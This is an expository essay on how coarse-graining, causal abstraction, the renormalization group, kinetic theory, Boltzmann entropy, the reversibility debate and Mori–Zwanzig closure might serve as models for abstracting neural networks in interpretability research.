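# Coarse-graining, renormalization and statistical mechanics as models for abstracting neural networks

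## What is a neural network's micro-state, and what would a macro-description be?

Coarse-graining means replacing the full description of a system with a few quantities computed from it. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so an engineer measures its temperature and pressure and works from those rather than from the position and velocity of every molecule. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of the bulk gas from the behaviour of its molecules. The renormalization group, a later technique, removes fine detail from a theory step by step and tracks how the theory changes. People who study artificial neural networks are interested in both because a large network also has billions of interacting parts, and there is no settled way to describe it at any higher level.

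A system's *micro-state* is a complete specification of the system at the chosen lower level. For air, this is the position and velocity of every molecule. A *macro-variable* is a quantity, such as temperature, that depends on the micro-state but takes the same value for many micro-states. It is obvious which numbers make up the micro-state of a gas, but not of a neural network, and a claim that holds for one choice of micro-state can fail for another.

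### How a network computes and how it learns

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes its basic unit, the neuron, as taking a weighted sum of incoming signals and comparing that sum with a threshold. The constants that multiply the signals are the *weights*, though the term is sometimes used loosely to include the thresholds. A neuron's output for a particular input is its *activation*. In one common type, the ReLU neuron, the activation equals the sum when the sum is positive and is zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. The activations of one layer are the incoming signals of the next, and the last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

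Training sets a neural network's weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into it: an architecture (the arrangement of layers), a dataset, a *loss* (a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data) and a learning rule. The usual rule computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Each step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times. The random numbers come from a generator with a chosen starting value, the *seed*, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights.

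Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and they conclude that a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because they are opaque. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same observation about interpretability, the field that tries to explain why a network gives the outputs it gives. They write that, in an obvious sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts. But a long table of weights doesn't help a person understand the network.

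*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the network by splitting it into simpler parts that researchers can study more or less separately. Neurons and layers, the obvious candidates, often don't match any single intelligible computation. Much of the field's work is therefore a search for better variables.

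Roberts and Yaida give an early warning about comparing a network with a gas. Swapping the velocities of two identical molecules changes nothing measurable, but training finely tunes a network's components, and the network produces useful output only with those particular tunings. Roberts and Yaida are still optimistic that large networks show simple regularities, but these have to coexist with a micro-state whose details somebody, or at least some procedure, set for a purpose.

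### Weights, activations, or one network out of many

In work on training, the micro-state is usually the full set of weights. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Its smallest example is a network with two weights, *a* and *w*, whose output is the product *aw*. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1. The output is therefore a macro-variable of the weights, and it fully describes what the network currently computes. If training then pushes the output towards 2, the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 in the first network and 4.25 in the second, because the rate depends on *a*² + *w*², which the product does not determine. Adding *a*² + *w*² to the description gives it closure, meaning that its present values are enough to determine its later ones. But the description then contains two numbers, so it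 is no smaller than the full set of weights.

In a larger example, Wang and colleagues train a network with 240 hidden ReLU neurons ("hidden" means between input and output) and 720 parameters on three inputs. Fifteen averages over groups of neurons reproduce its outputs on those inputs to about one part in 10¹³, over a short stretch of training in which no neuron switches on or off at any of the three. Those 15 averages need not determine the output at any fourth input. For a well-behaved class of such networks, Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth description that gives the exact output at every input needs at least two numbers per neuron. Here that means at least 480 numbers instead of 720, which hardly counts as a macro-description. How far one can compress the weights depends heavily on what the compressed version has to predict.

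Bushnaq and colleagues also work at the level of weights, on a small language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, chosen so that only a small fraction of the pieces matters on any one input. The full set of pieces keeps all the information in the weights. An analyst coarse-grains afterwards by ignoring the pieces that make no difference on a particular input.

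The second candidate for the micro-state is the set of all activations on one input. The weights stay fixed, somewhat like the forces between molecules, and each new input produces a new micro-state. Neuroscientists use the term in the same way. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) represents each biological neuron by +1 if it fires in a short time window and −1 if it stays silent, and treats the list of these values as the microscopic state. It suggests that macroscopic states might correspond to an animal's percepts or plans.

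The Hopfield network is a clean artificial case. Every neuron connects to every other, and the designer sets the weights so that certain patterns of activity are stable. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) describes the network's state with one number per stored pattern instead of one per neuron. Each number is the overlap between the current activity and that pattern, which is large when the network has nearly settled into it.

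In a language model, a macro-variable of the activations might record whether the subject of the current sentence is singular or plural, with the information spread over thousands of neurons. Many interpretability methods look for such variables by fitting simpler functions to the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the resulting summary of the activations is hard to relate to the weights that carry out the computation, and hard to use for predicting what an edit to those weights would do.

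The third usage concerns the ensemble of all networks that the same training procedure could have produced from different seeds. A micro-state is still a list of weights, but it is now one trained network in this ensemble, and the goal is to describe what such networks typically do. Roberts and Yaida take this approach. Random starting weights lead to a probability distribution over trained networks, and a main aim of their book is to calculate it. A useful macro-variable here takes nearly the same value in almost every network in the ensemble.

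Some quantities barely change between networks trained from different random seeds, while others change a great deal. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Picard, who trained an image classifier from 50 seeds and found that its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.1%. The paper itself studies certified robustness, roughly the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small disturbance changes the network's answer. Over ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst networks were 83% apart. The two standard deviations come from separate experiments, so their exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large. Accuracy seems to be a property of the training recipe, whereas certified robustness, at least in those experiments, depends on the individual network and has to be measured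 for each one.

Internal structure can recur across seeds too. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares small language models trained from several seeds and reports much the same large-scale arrangement in each, with some unexplained differences. The paper calls this "universality", which in interpretability means that similar features appear in different networks. Physicists use the word more strictly, for identical large-scale behaviour in systems that differ microscopically.

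### Causal abstraction as a test

The most developed test of whether an average can stand in for the things averaged is *causal abstraction*. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a series of definitions of it, building on earlier work by Rubenstein and colleagues. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. A simpler model is an abstraction of a detailed one if there is a map from detailed states to simple states under which two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene in the detailed model, work out the consequences and map the resulting state to a simple one. The second is to translate the intervention into the simple model and work out the consequences there.

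In a simple example, two hidden units with activations u₁ and u₂ feed an output equal to (u₁ + u₂)/2 + c, where c is a constant. The proposed macro-variable is the mean activation, S = (u₁ + u₂)/2, and the proposed macro-model has a single rule, output = S + c. If we force the units to 5 and 1, the detailed network outputs 3 + c. The macro-model gives the same output, since S = 3. Forcing both units to 3 leaves S and the output unchanged. The detailed network and the macro-model agree for every other pair of values too, so S passes the test.

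If the output weights are changed to 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 4.6 + c with the units at 5 and 1, and 3.0 + c with both at 3. S equals 3 in both cases, so S fails as a macro-description because the output cannot be computed from S alone.

The test depends on which interventions are allowed. Forcing u₁ to 5 and leaving u₂ alone doesn't determine S, so it doesn't correspond to setting S to a particular value in the macro-model. The example allows only interventions that set both units together. Beckers and Halpern also treat a version with any number of units in two successive layers, where the average of the first layer predicts the average of the second if every unit in the first has the same total weight on the second. The equal weights of ½ meet that condition, but the weights 0.9 and 0.1 don't.

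The second network does have a one-number summary, 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂, but we can find it only by looking at what comes after the two units, since nothing about the units themselves favours one average over another. If we add a second output that weights the units equally, this summary is no longer enough. We then need both averages, which is two numbers for two units. Wang and colleagues prove in general that a smooth, exact macro-description needs at least as many numbers as there are independent ways for the outputs of interest to respond to small changes in the micro-state.

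The error can also be large or small. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the rule output = S + c is off by 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂), which is 1.6 when the activations are 5 and 1. If the two activations never differ by more than 0.1 on the inputs that matter, the error never exceeds 0.04, and S is accurate enough for many purposes. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version of causal abstraction along these lines. The analyst chooses a measure of the mismatch between the two routes and a probability distribution over interventions, then reports a statistic such as the average mismatch. Such a score reflects little of the mismatch on inputs or interventions to which the chosen distribution gives little weight.

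How much passing the test means depends on how freely one may choose the map. Beckers and Halpern show that under the earlier definition, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other if the probabilities are chosen suitably and no real interventions are allowed. They fix this by making the map between states determine how interventions translate, and by requiring every simple state to correspond to some detailed state. Even then, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network maps onto any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. Most interpretability work avoids this by using linear maps, such as the mean S. This restriction is sensible, but it is a hypothesis about how networks store information and doesn't follow from the definition of causal abstraction.

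### Autonomy, and what physics might supply

An explanation that uses S is partly independent of the two units beneath it. *Explanatory autonomy* is the degree to which a macro-level explanation is complete without micro-level detail. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. "Red" is the better explanation, and the exact shade adds nothing to it.

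Whether a macro-description is autonomous depends on the question it is used to answer. In the network with equal weights, S explains the output completely, because once S is given, the separate values of u₁ and u₂ make no further difference. But S doesn't explain why the two output weights are equal. To explain that, we need the history of the weights during training.

In the toy example, somebody also proposed S in advance, and two lines of arithmetic were enough to check it. A network with billions of weights comes with no proposed S and no easy way to check one, so researchers turn to physics. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope the renormalization group will suggest questions and tools for coarse-graining weights, activations, text or data. They do not claim that networks obey it in its strict sense.

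First, Greenspan and colleagues want a way to find the macro-variables. In physics, distance or energy separates coarse structure from fine. A network has no such obvious ordering, and they treat the right notion of scale as still to be discovered.

Physics should also explain why the remaining detail can be dropped. S worked because two weights happened to be equal. A theory would have to explain why training should produce such arrangements, or why the differences between units should become negligible when there are very many units.

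The last requirement is a test for when the detail cannot be dropped. In the network with weights 0.9 and 0.1, an analyst who saw only inputs that move the two units together would readily accept S. Greenspan and colleagues ask for a guaranteed bound on the influence of whatever a description leaves out or, failing that, a diagnostic that detects when that influence is no longer small.

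## How was thermodynamics recovered from statistical mechanics?

Physicists had a working theory of heat before they had settled whether molecules exist. Thermodynamics relates quantities measurable on a whole sample, such as pressure, volume and temperature. Its second law adds entropy, a quantity whose total in an isolated system never decreases. Statistical mechanics had to derive the laws of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules. Two centuries of experiments on gases had already supplied the macro-variables, whereas interpretability researchers have to search for theirs.

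### Pressure and temperature

The simplest success is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Experimenters knew the law long before anyone could explain it. The derivation in *Kinetic Theory*, a university teaching text, assumes a large number of identical molecules that are far apart compared with their size, interact only when they collide, and are equally likely to move in any direction.

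A molecule of mass m approaches a wall of area A at speed v, measured at right angles to the wall. It bounces off at the same speed, so its momentum changes from mv to −mv and the wall receives 2mv. During a short time Δt, only molecules within a distance vΔt can reach the wall. That region is a fraction AvΔt/V of the box's volume V, and half the molecules in it are moving toward the wall. If n molecules in the box have this speed, the wall receives n × (AvΔt/2V) × 2mv, which is nmv²AΔt/V. Dividing by Δt gives the force, and dividing the force by A gives the pressure, nmv²/V.

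Adding up the contributions of all the speeds gives P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average over molecules. This v is only one of the three components of a molecule's velocity. Since no direction is special, ⟨v²⟩ is a third of the average squared speed, and the result becomes

PV = (2/3) N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule).

The experimental law has NkT on the right-hand side instead. The two equations agree if the mean kinetic energy per molecule is (3/2)kT, so the temperature of an ideal gas is a measure of the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

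This last step is an identification, since Newton's laws don't mention temperature. It does more than define temperature, because it has a testable consequence for the heat capacity of a gas. If all the energy of a gas is the kinetic energy of molecules moving from place to place, warming one mole (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) by one degree at constant volume should take 2.98 calories. The measured figure for both argon and helium is 2.98. Nitrogen needs 4.93 and carbon dioxide 6.75, because their molecules also take up energy by rotating or vibrating. So the shape of the molecule affects the heat capacity of a gas, but not the relation between its pressure, volume and temperature.

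A mean is useful only if the quantity stays close to it. Suppose the gas exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. Each of its N molecules has three velocity components, and the kinetic energy in each component has mean kT/2 and variance (kT)²/2. The means add, and so do the variances, because the components vary independently. The total kinetic energy therefore has mean 3NkT/2 and standard deviation kT√(3N/2). The relative fluctuation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √(2/(3N)), or about 0.82/√N. That is 82% for one molecule, 8% for a hundred, and 8 × 10⁻¹² for the 10²² molecules in roughly half a litre of air, which is too small for a thermometer to detect.

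The average is steady because there are very many molecules and they vary almost independently of one another. If they all sped up and slowed down together, the relative fluctuation would stay at 82% however many there were.

### Entropy as a count of micro-states

Thermodynamics defines a system's change in entropy as the heat that enters it divided by the temperature, summed along a reversible path. Ludwig Boltzmann proposed a microscopic counterpart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) gives in its modern form. Each set of values of the chosen macro-variables corresponds to a collection of micro-states, and Boltzmann's entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of that collection's size.

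Suppose a box holds four molecules and we record only how many are in the left half. There is one way to have all four there and six ways to have two on each side, so the even split has higher entropy. Now let N molecules expand from half the box to fill the whole box at constant temperature. Each molecule has twice as much room, so the number of available micro-states grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2. Thermodynamics gives the same answer. If the gas expands slowly against a piston, it does work NkT ln 2 and takes in the same amount of heat, and dividing that heat by T gives an entropy increase of Nk ln 2.

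Because entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of micro-states, a small difference in entropy can mean an enormous difference in that number. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) considers two states whose entropies differ by a millionth of a calorie divided by room temperature. He calculates that one has e to the power 10¹⁶ times as many micro-states as the other. (The exponent should be nearer 10¹⁵, but this hardly weakens the point.) He thinks nothing more is needed to understand why entropy rises, since overwhelmingly more micro-states are available at higher entropy.

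The physicist Edwin Jaynes concluded from this definition that entropy depends on which macro-variables we choose, because they determine the size of the collection. Two experimenters who choose different macro-variables can correctly assign different entropies to the same gas, even with every molecule in the same place.

His example supposes that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which no present-day experiment can tell apart. A partition separates half a mole of A1 from half a mole of A2 at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. A chemist today sees argon mixing with argon and records no entropy change, which correctly accounts for every measurement she can make.

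Later, somebody discovers a material, which Jaynes calls Whifnium, that lets A2 through and blocks A1. A piston made of it lets A1 expand into the whole container and do work while A2 passes through. A second hypothetical material, which blocks only A2, lets a second piston extract work from A2. At 300 kelvin, the two pistons together yield about 1,700 joules of work, energy that the gas absorbs as heat from its surroundings. A chemist who owns these pistons must say that mixing raises the entropy of the gas, because uncontrolled mixing wastes work she could have extracted. The uncontrolled mixing may be identical before and after the discovery, down to the path of each atom.

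A chemist who knew nothing of the two kinds of argon would see the pistons turn heat entirely into work while the argon apparently stayed the same, which violates the second law as she understands it. Jaynes therefore restates the law: nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the macro-variables that define it, but somebody who controls an extra variable may seem to do so.

Some physicists dislike this view because it appears to put entropy in the observer's head. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that on a purely epistemic view an ice cube melts when an observer becomes ignorant enough of it. This objection works against the idea that entropy is only ignorance. It is weaker against the argon example, because the two chemists differ in equipment as well as knowledge, and the pistons would deliver the same 1,700 joules whatever anyone believed. Once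 we fix the macro-variables, the number of micro-states that share their values doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs either.

The macro-variables still have to be chosen. Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, note that one observer will treat all carbon as the same while another separates carbon-12 from carbon-14, and that no law of nature determines who is right. They propose grouping micro-states that quickly turn into one another, so that the macro-variables change slowly. This gives a physical reason for the grouping, but the grouping still depends on how long one intends to observe the system.

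### The reversibility objection

In 1872 Boltzmann seemed to have derived the second law from mechanics. He described a dilute gas by f(v), the fraction of molecules at each velocity, and found an equation for how collisions change f. He then proved that H, the average of ln f over the molecules, never rises, and that it stops falling only when the velocities have reached their equilibrium distribution. H looks like entropy with the sign reversed, so the proof appeared to show that entropy never falls.

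Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If a gas spreads from the left half of a box into the whole of it, and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, each molecule retraces its path and the gas gathers in the left half again. The reversal leaves the gas's density, temperature and pressure unchanged, so no macro-variable indicates that the gas is about to contract. Ernst Zermelo added in 1896 that, by a theorem of Poincaré's, a gas in a closed box must eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting state. Mechanics alone therefore cannot prove that entropy always rises.

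Boltzmann's proof must then assume something besides mechanics, and that assumption is in his count of collisions. He took the number of collisions between molecules with velocities v₁ and v₂ to be proportional to f(v₁) × f(v₂), which treats the molecules as independent before they collide. They are not independent afterwards, because the collision correlates their velocities, so the assumption gives the proof a direction in time. After Loschmidt's reversal, the molecules about to collide are the ones that had just collided, and the assumption fails for them.

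In 1975, Oscar Lanford showed from mechanics that Boltzmann's equation holds to good accuracy for most initial micro-states of a very dilute gas of hard spheres. His proof covers only about two-fifths of the average time between a molecule's collisions, which is far too short for a gas to fill a box. Deng, Hani and Ma removed this limit in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). Their derivation holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, and in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025) they continue from there to the equations of fluid flow. A gap remains, because mathematicians know only in particular settings that well-behaved solutions of Boltzmann's equation exist for long times, as *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) points out.

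The longer derivation is consistent with Loschmidt's objection, because it still needs a probabilistic assumption that doesn't follow from Newton's laws. Deng and colleagues assume that the initial state is random and that its molecules are very nearly independent. They need this assumption only at the start, which is a large improvement, since Boltzmann had to assume independence at every collision.

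The assumption is weak if every available micro-state is equally probable. Motion under Newton's laws preserves the size of any collection of micro-states, so the micro-states that will bring the gas into the left half at a given later time are exactly as numerous as those in which it is already there. They make up a fraction 1/2ᴺ of all the micro-states available to the gas at that energy, which is negligible when N is 10²². This argument is the core of most modern replies to Loschmidt, including the *typicality* account, which says that the gas ends up in equilibrium because almost all of its micro-states are equilibrium ones.

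Critics of this account reply that the overwhelming majority of micro-states being equilibrium ones doesn't explain why a system reaches equilibrium. A system in which nothing ever moved would have the same majority and never reach it. An older approach adds dynamics by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that a system spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size. An ergodic gas would be in equilibrium nearly always. But many systems that obey thermodynamics are not ergodic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists solids and even the ideal gas among them. Another proposal defines equilibrium as the macro-state in which a system spends most of its time. This definition includes the dynamics, but one then has to establish which systems have an equilibrium at all.

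Equal probability also gives absurd answers about the past. Suppose we find a gas half spread through its box. Almost all the micro-states that fit this description lead to a more evenly spread gas later, which is correct. But because Newton's laws are symmetric in time, almost all of them also came from a more evenly spread gas earlier, which is not how the gas got there. The philosopher David Albert deals with this by adding the *Past Hypothesis*, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and counting only micro-states compatible with that beginning. John Earman replied that the entropy of the early universe has no clear definition in general relativity, so the hypothesis is "not even false". Meacham's *The Meta-Reversibility Objection* argues that the hypothesis leaves some reversibility problems for those who read the probabilities as rational indifference between micro-states.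 For a gas in a laboratory, we can make the weaker assumption that an experimenter put it in the left half of the box, but we still have to explain why equal probability is right for a gas prepared this way.

Josiah Willard Gibbs's definition of entropy has a similar difficulty. Gibbs assigned a probability to every micro-state and computed entropy from the whole distribution, but under Newton's laws this entropy stays exactly constant, even while a gas expands. To make it rise, he divided the space of micro-states into small cells and averaged the probability within each. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, calls this averaging arbitrary because classical mechanics has no natural cell size, and prefers Jaynes's alternative of recomputing the entropy at each stage from the measured macro-variables.

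The detail that averaging discards can still affect later measurements. In the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn reported in 1950, the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei start out aligned and drift out of step until their combined signal vanishes. A radio pulse then in effect reverses the drift, and the signal returns. This is close to a laboratory version of Loschmidt's reversal. Someone who had recorded only the vanished signal would have thought the sample was in equilibrium. Philosophers still disagree about whether the experiment refutes Gibbs's averaging or only shows its limits.

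All of these replies give up the original second law, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Statistical mechanics recovers a weaker law, that a noticeable decrease in a large system is so improbable that nobody should expect to see one. The wait for Zermelo's recurrence is typically longer than the age of the universe. Statistical mechanics therefore corrected thermodynamics as well as explaining it, and whether this counts as a reduction is still disputed.

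### Why the gas was a favourable case

Experiments had already supplied the macro-variables and the laws connecting them. The kinetic calculation yields a mean kinetic energy, and it became a theory of temperature only because its result could be compared with a known law that included temperature. The same is true of Boltzmann's count of micro-states, which could be checked against entropies that engineers obtained from heat and temperature.

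Conservation laws also helped. A molecule in air collides billions of times a second, so its velocity changes constantly. But each collision conserves total energy and momentum, which is why the pressure calculation could ignore collisions between molecules. In an isolated gas the total energy doesn't change, and the energy in one region can change only by flowing across its boundary. These few quantities therefore last long enough to measure, even though collisions quickly scramble almost everything else about the micro-state.

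The pressure of a gas at equilibrium doesn't depend on the gas's history. Two samples of argon with the same number of atoms, volume and temperature have the same pressure, whether they were heated or compressed to reach that state. Shalizi and Moore give the ideal gas near equilibrium as their obvious example of closure. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, calls such cases conditional irrelevance. The molecules determine the pressure, but once we know the macro-variables, we learn nothing more about it from further facts about individual molecules. This is much less reliable away from equilibrium, where a gas in the middle of a violent expansion may not even have a single temperature.

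Finally, the parts are interchangeable. Each argon atom contributes to the pressure by the same formula, so a plain average weights every atom correctly. One can calculate the pressure without knowing which atom has which speed.

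## When does a coarse description have laws of its own?

The macro-variables of a gas at equilibrium have closure, meaning that their present values determine their later values, or at least the probabilities of those values, without further micro-detail. A macro-description with this property has laws of its own, which relate the macro-variables only to one another. Most quantities that one could compute from a micro-state lack closure.

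### Merging two states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The table below gives a chain with three states, along with an altered row for B.

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B, altered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

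Suppose an observer cannot tell A from B and sees only a merged state, M. The system moves to C with probability 0.2 from either A or B, so the probability of moving from M to C is always 0.2. From C, the system enters M with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. M and C therefore form an exact two-state chain, and knowing whether the system is in A or B would not improve the observer's predictions of M and C.

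With the altered row, the probability of leaving M is 0.2 from A but 0.6 from B. The observer can't see which of the two the system is in, but its past now helps her guess. A system that has just arrived from C is in A with probability 0.4 and in B with probability 0.6, so its exit probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. If it stays in M for another step, it is slightly more likely to be in A than before, and the exit probability falls to 0.414. After one more step in M it is 0.405, and it continues to approach 0.40. The exit probability therefore depends on how long the system has been in M, even though the macro-state is the same throughout.

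In this case the failure is mild. The gap between the exit probability and 0.40 shrinks by a factor of about three at each step. Once the system has visited C, the error in the exit probability is at most 0.02 for a two-state chain that fixes it at 0.42. The error is much larger if an experimenter places the system in A, because the true exit probability is then 0.2.

A chain can have more than one closed macro-description, and even a perfectly closed one may not be useful. In the original chain, we could have merged A with C instead, since both go to B with probability 0.3. That merger also works in the altered chain, but there B also goes to itself with probability 0.3. The resulting two-state chain is equivalent to repeatedly flipping a biased coin, so its present state doesn't help predict the next one.

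Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for the training of a network. A set of macro-variables has exact closure if and only if any two settings of the weights that agree on the macro-variables also agree on how fast those variables change. This is why 15 averages were enough for their network of 240 neurons. They grouped the neurons by which training inputs switch them on. All neurons in a group receive the same error signals, so the group's averages change at rates that depend only on the averages. If a training input starts or stops switching a neuron on, the neuron moves to another group, and updating the averages then requires that neuron's own weights.

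### What the discarded variables leave behind

When closure fails, the *Mori–Zwanzig* result describes what is missing. It is named after the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, and a system with two variables is enough to show how it works. We keep x and discard y. At each step, the new x is ax + by and the new y is cx + dy, where a, b, c and d are constants. The present y is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier values of x, plus whatever remains of its own starting value y₀. Substituting this sum into the rule for x gives

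xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + bc (xₙ₋₁ + d xₙ₋₂ + d² xₙ₋₃ + …) + b dⁿ y₀.

The first term is a law for x alone. The second is a *memory* term, because past values of x affected y and y now affects x. The third is called the *noise* term because it looks like a random disturbance to somebody who doesn't know y₀, although nothing in this example is random. Mori and Zwanzig showed that one can split the dynamics of far more complicated systems in the same way, exactly and for any choice of macro-variables.

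Both extra terms are small if b is small, meaning that y hardly affects x. The memory term is also small if x hardly affects y. If the two variables affect each other, d matters a lot because it determines how quickly past influences on y fade. At d = 0.1, an influence shrinks to a tenth of its size with each step, while at d = 0.99 it takes about 69 steps to halve.

We can also absorb the memory term into the law, even when it isn't small, if the effect of past values on y fades within a few steps and x barely changes in that time. The past values of x in the sum are then nearly equal to the present one, so the memory term is close to bc/(1 − d) times the present x. This is one form of *separation of scales*, a gap between fast and slow (or fine and coarse) behaviour that lets us ignore the fast part with a bounded error.

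Robertson describes how physicists use this method to derive equations that work in only one direction of time from mechanics that works equally well in both. They replace the full probability distribution over micro-states with a coarser one that omits, for example, correlations between particles. The equation for the coarser distribution has a memory term and a term for the omitted part of the initial state. Physicists remove both terms by assuming that the memory is short and that the initial state contains no finely balanced correlations. Loschmidt's reversed gas violates the second assumption.

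The Mori–Zwanzig equation is exact for any choice of macro-variables, so the fact that it holds is no evidence that a particular choice is good. It is also hard to use, because the memory weights and the behaviour of the discarded variables are generally unknown, so researchers estimate the weights from data and cut the memory off after a fixed number of steps (*Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, 2026). A description with few variables also tends to miss some of the slow dynamics, which makes the memory hard to estimate accurately (*Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, 2026). It is therefore best to keep the slow variables and discard the fast ones, if one can tell them apart.

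Some information about a network's starting weights can survive training, however long it lasts. For the network with two weights, *a* and *w*, Wang and colleagues show that if the training steps are very small, a combination of *aw* and *a*² + *w*² stays constant. This combination equals (*a*² − *w*²)², so training doesn't change the difference between the squared weights. For example, we can train the networks that start at (1, 1) and (2, ½) until both output 2, and then raise the target to 3. The output starts to rise at a rate of 4 in the first network and about 5.48 in the second. The starting weights still affect how each network learns, even though the two outputs matched both before training and when the target was raised.

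### Memory across the layers of a network

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, apply the result to the layers of a network instead of its training. The micro-state is now the set of activations on one input, and each layer counts as one step of time. Working backwards from the output, they find the linear function of each layer's activations that best fits the final output and treat the remainder as the discarded part. The memory term is the effect of these remainders on the output.

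Venturi and Li's example has two layers of 20 neurons and takes a single number as input. Each neuron applies tanh, an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero. If the linear fit is good enough to replace the second layer, the network needs 61 parameters instead of 480. When Venturi and Li capped the size of the second layer's weights at 0.1 during training, the remainder was 0.00075 times the size of the linear function that reads the output from the last layer.

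This memory term is small, but the cap on the weights probably explains most of that. Small weights keep tanh nearly linear, so a second layer can add little that a single layer couldn't do. Venturi and Li note that ordinary training, which has no such cap, doesn't guarantee a small memory term.

They also prove that adding suitable random noise at every layer makes the memory term decay with depth, whatever the weights. The noise erases fine distinctions between activations, but it also changes the function the network computes. These results are therefore more useful for building a compressible network than for showing that an existing one is compressible.

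### Macro-states that predict their own future

Shalizi and Moore propose using closure to decide what counts as a macro-state. They start from what an observer can measure, and accept that this choice is partly subjective. Two histories of measurements belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might measure later. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information, and they always have closure. A good set of macro-variables is one whose current values determine the causal state, so that the current macro-state is enough to predict later ones.

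In the altered Markov chain, an observer who sees only M and C has to count the steps since the last visit to C, because each count gives a different exit probability. Her causal states are "in C", "one step in M", "two steps in M" and so on without end. If she can also tell A from B, three states are enough. Adding the right variable can therefore require far fewer states than keeping a long record.

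Magnets are a real example of this choice. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was in before. A physicist can either track that history or measure the current magnetization along with the current field, and the two descriptions are equivalent.

Shalizi and Moore's method guarantees that a closed description exists, but that description may need an enormous number of variables. A spin glass, for example, is a disordered magnet whose atoms exert conflicting pulls on one another, so it can get stuck in a great many different arrangements. Its response to a magnetic field varies with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. Shalizi and Moore argue that its dependence on history can still be removed, but the macro-variables are then the probabilities of being in each of these arrangements.

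Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by the fraction of the information in a state that helps to predict the future. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, the internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying it takes 33.3 bits on average, and 28.9 of those bits, or 87%, help to predict the following values when one measures every millisecond. Specifying the micro-state takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict later micro-states, even with steps of a nanosecond. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse description *emerges* from a finer one when this fraction is higher for the coarse one. The measure needs some care, since a quantity that varied between samples but never changed within one would score 100%.

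Several levels of description can be correct at once because different starting measurements lead to different causal states. To predict how a fluid flows, one needs the density and velocity in each region, which is far more than one needs to predict its total energy.

### Detail that matters and can still be ignored

Closure is closely related to the dispute over whether sciences such as psychology are autonomous from physics. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they are. Barry Loewer objected that, on Fodor's own assumptions, the physical facts fix the psychological facts. If autonomy requires that higher-level facts could differ while the physical facts stayed the same, temperature isn't autonomous from molecules either.

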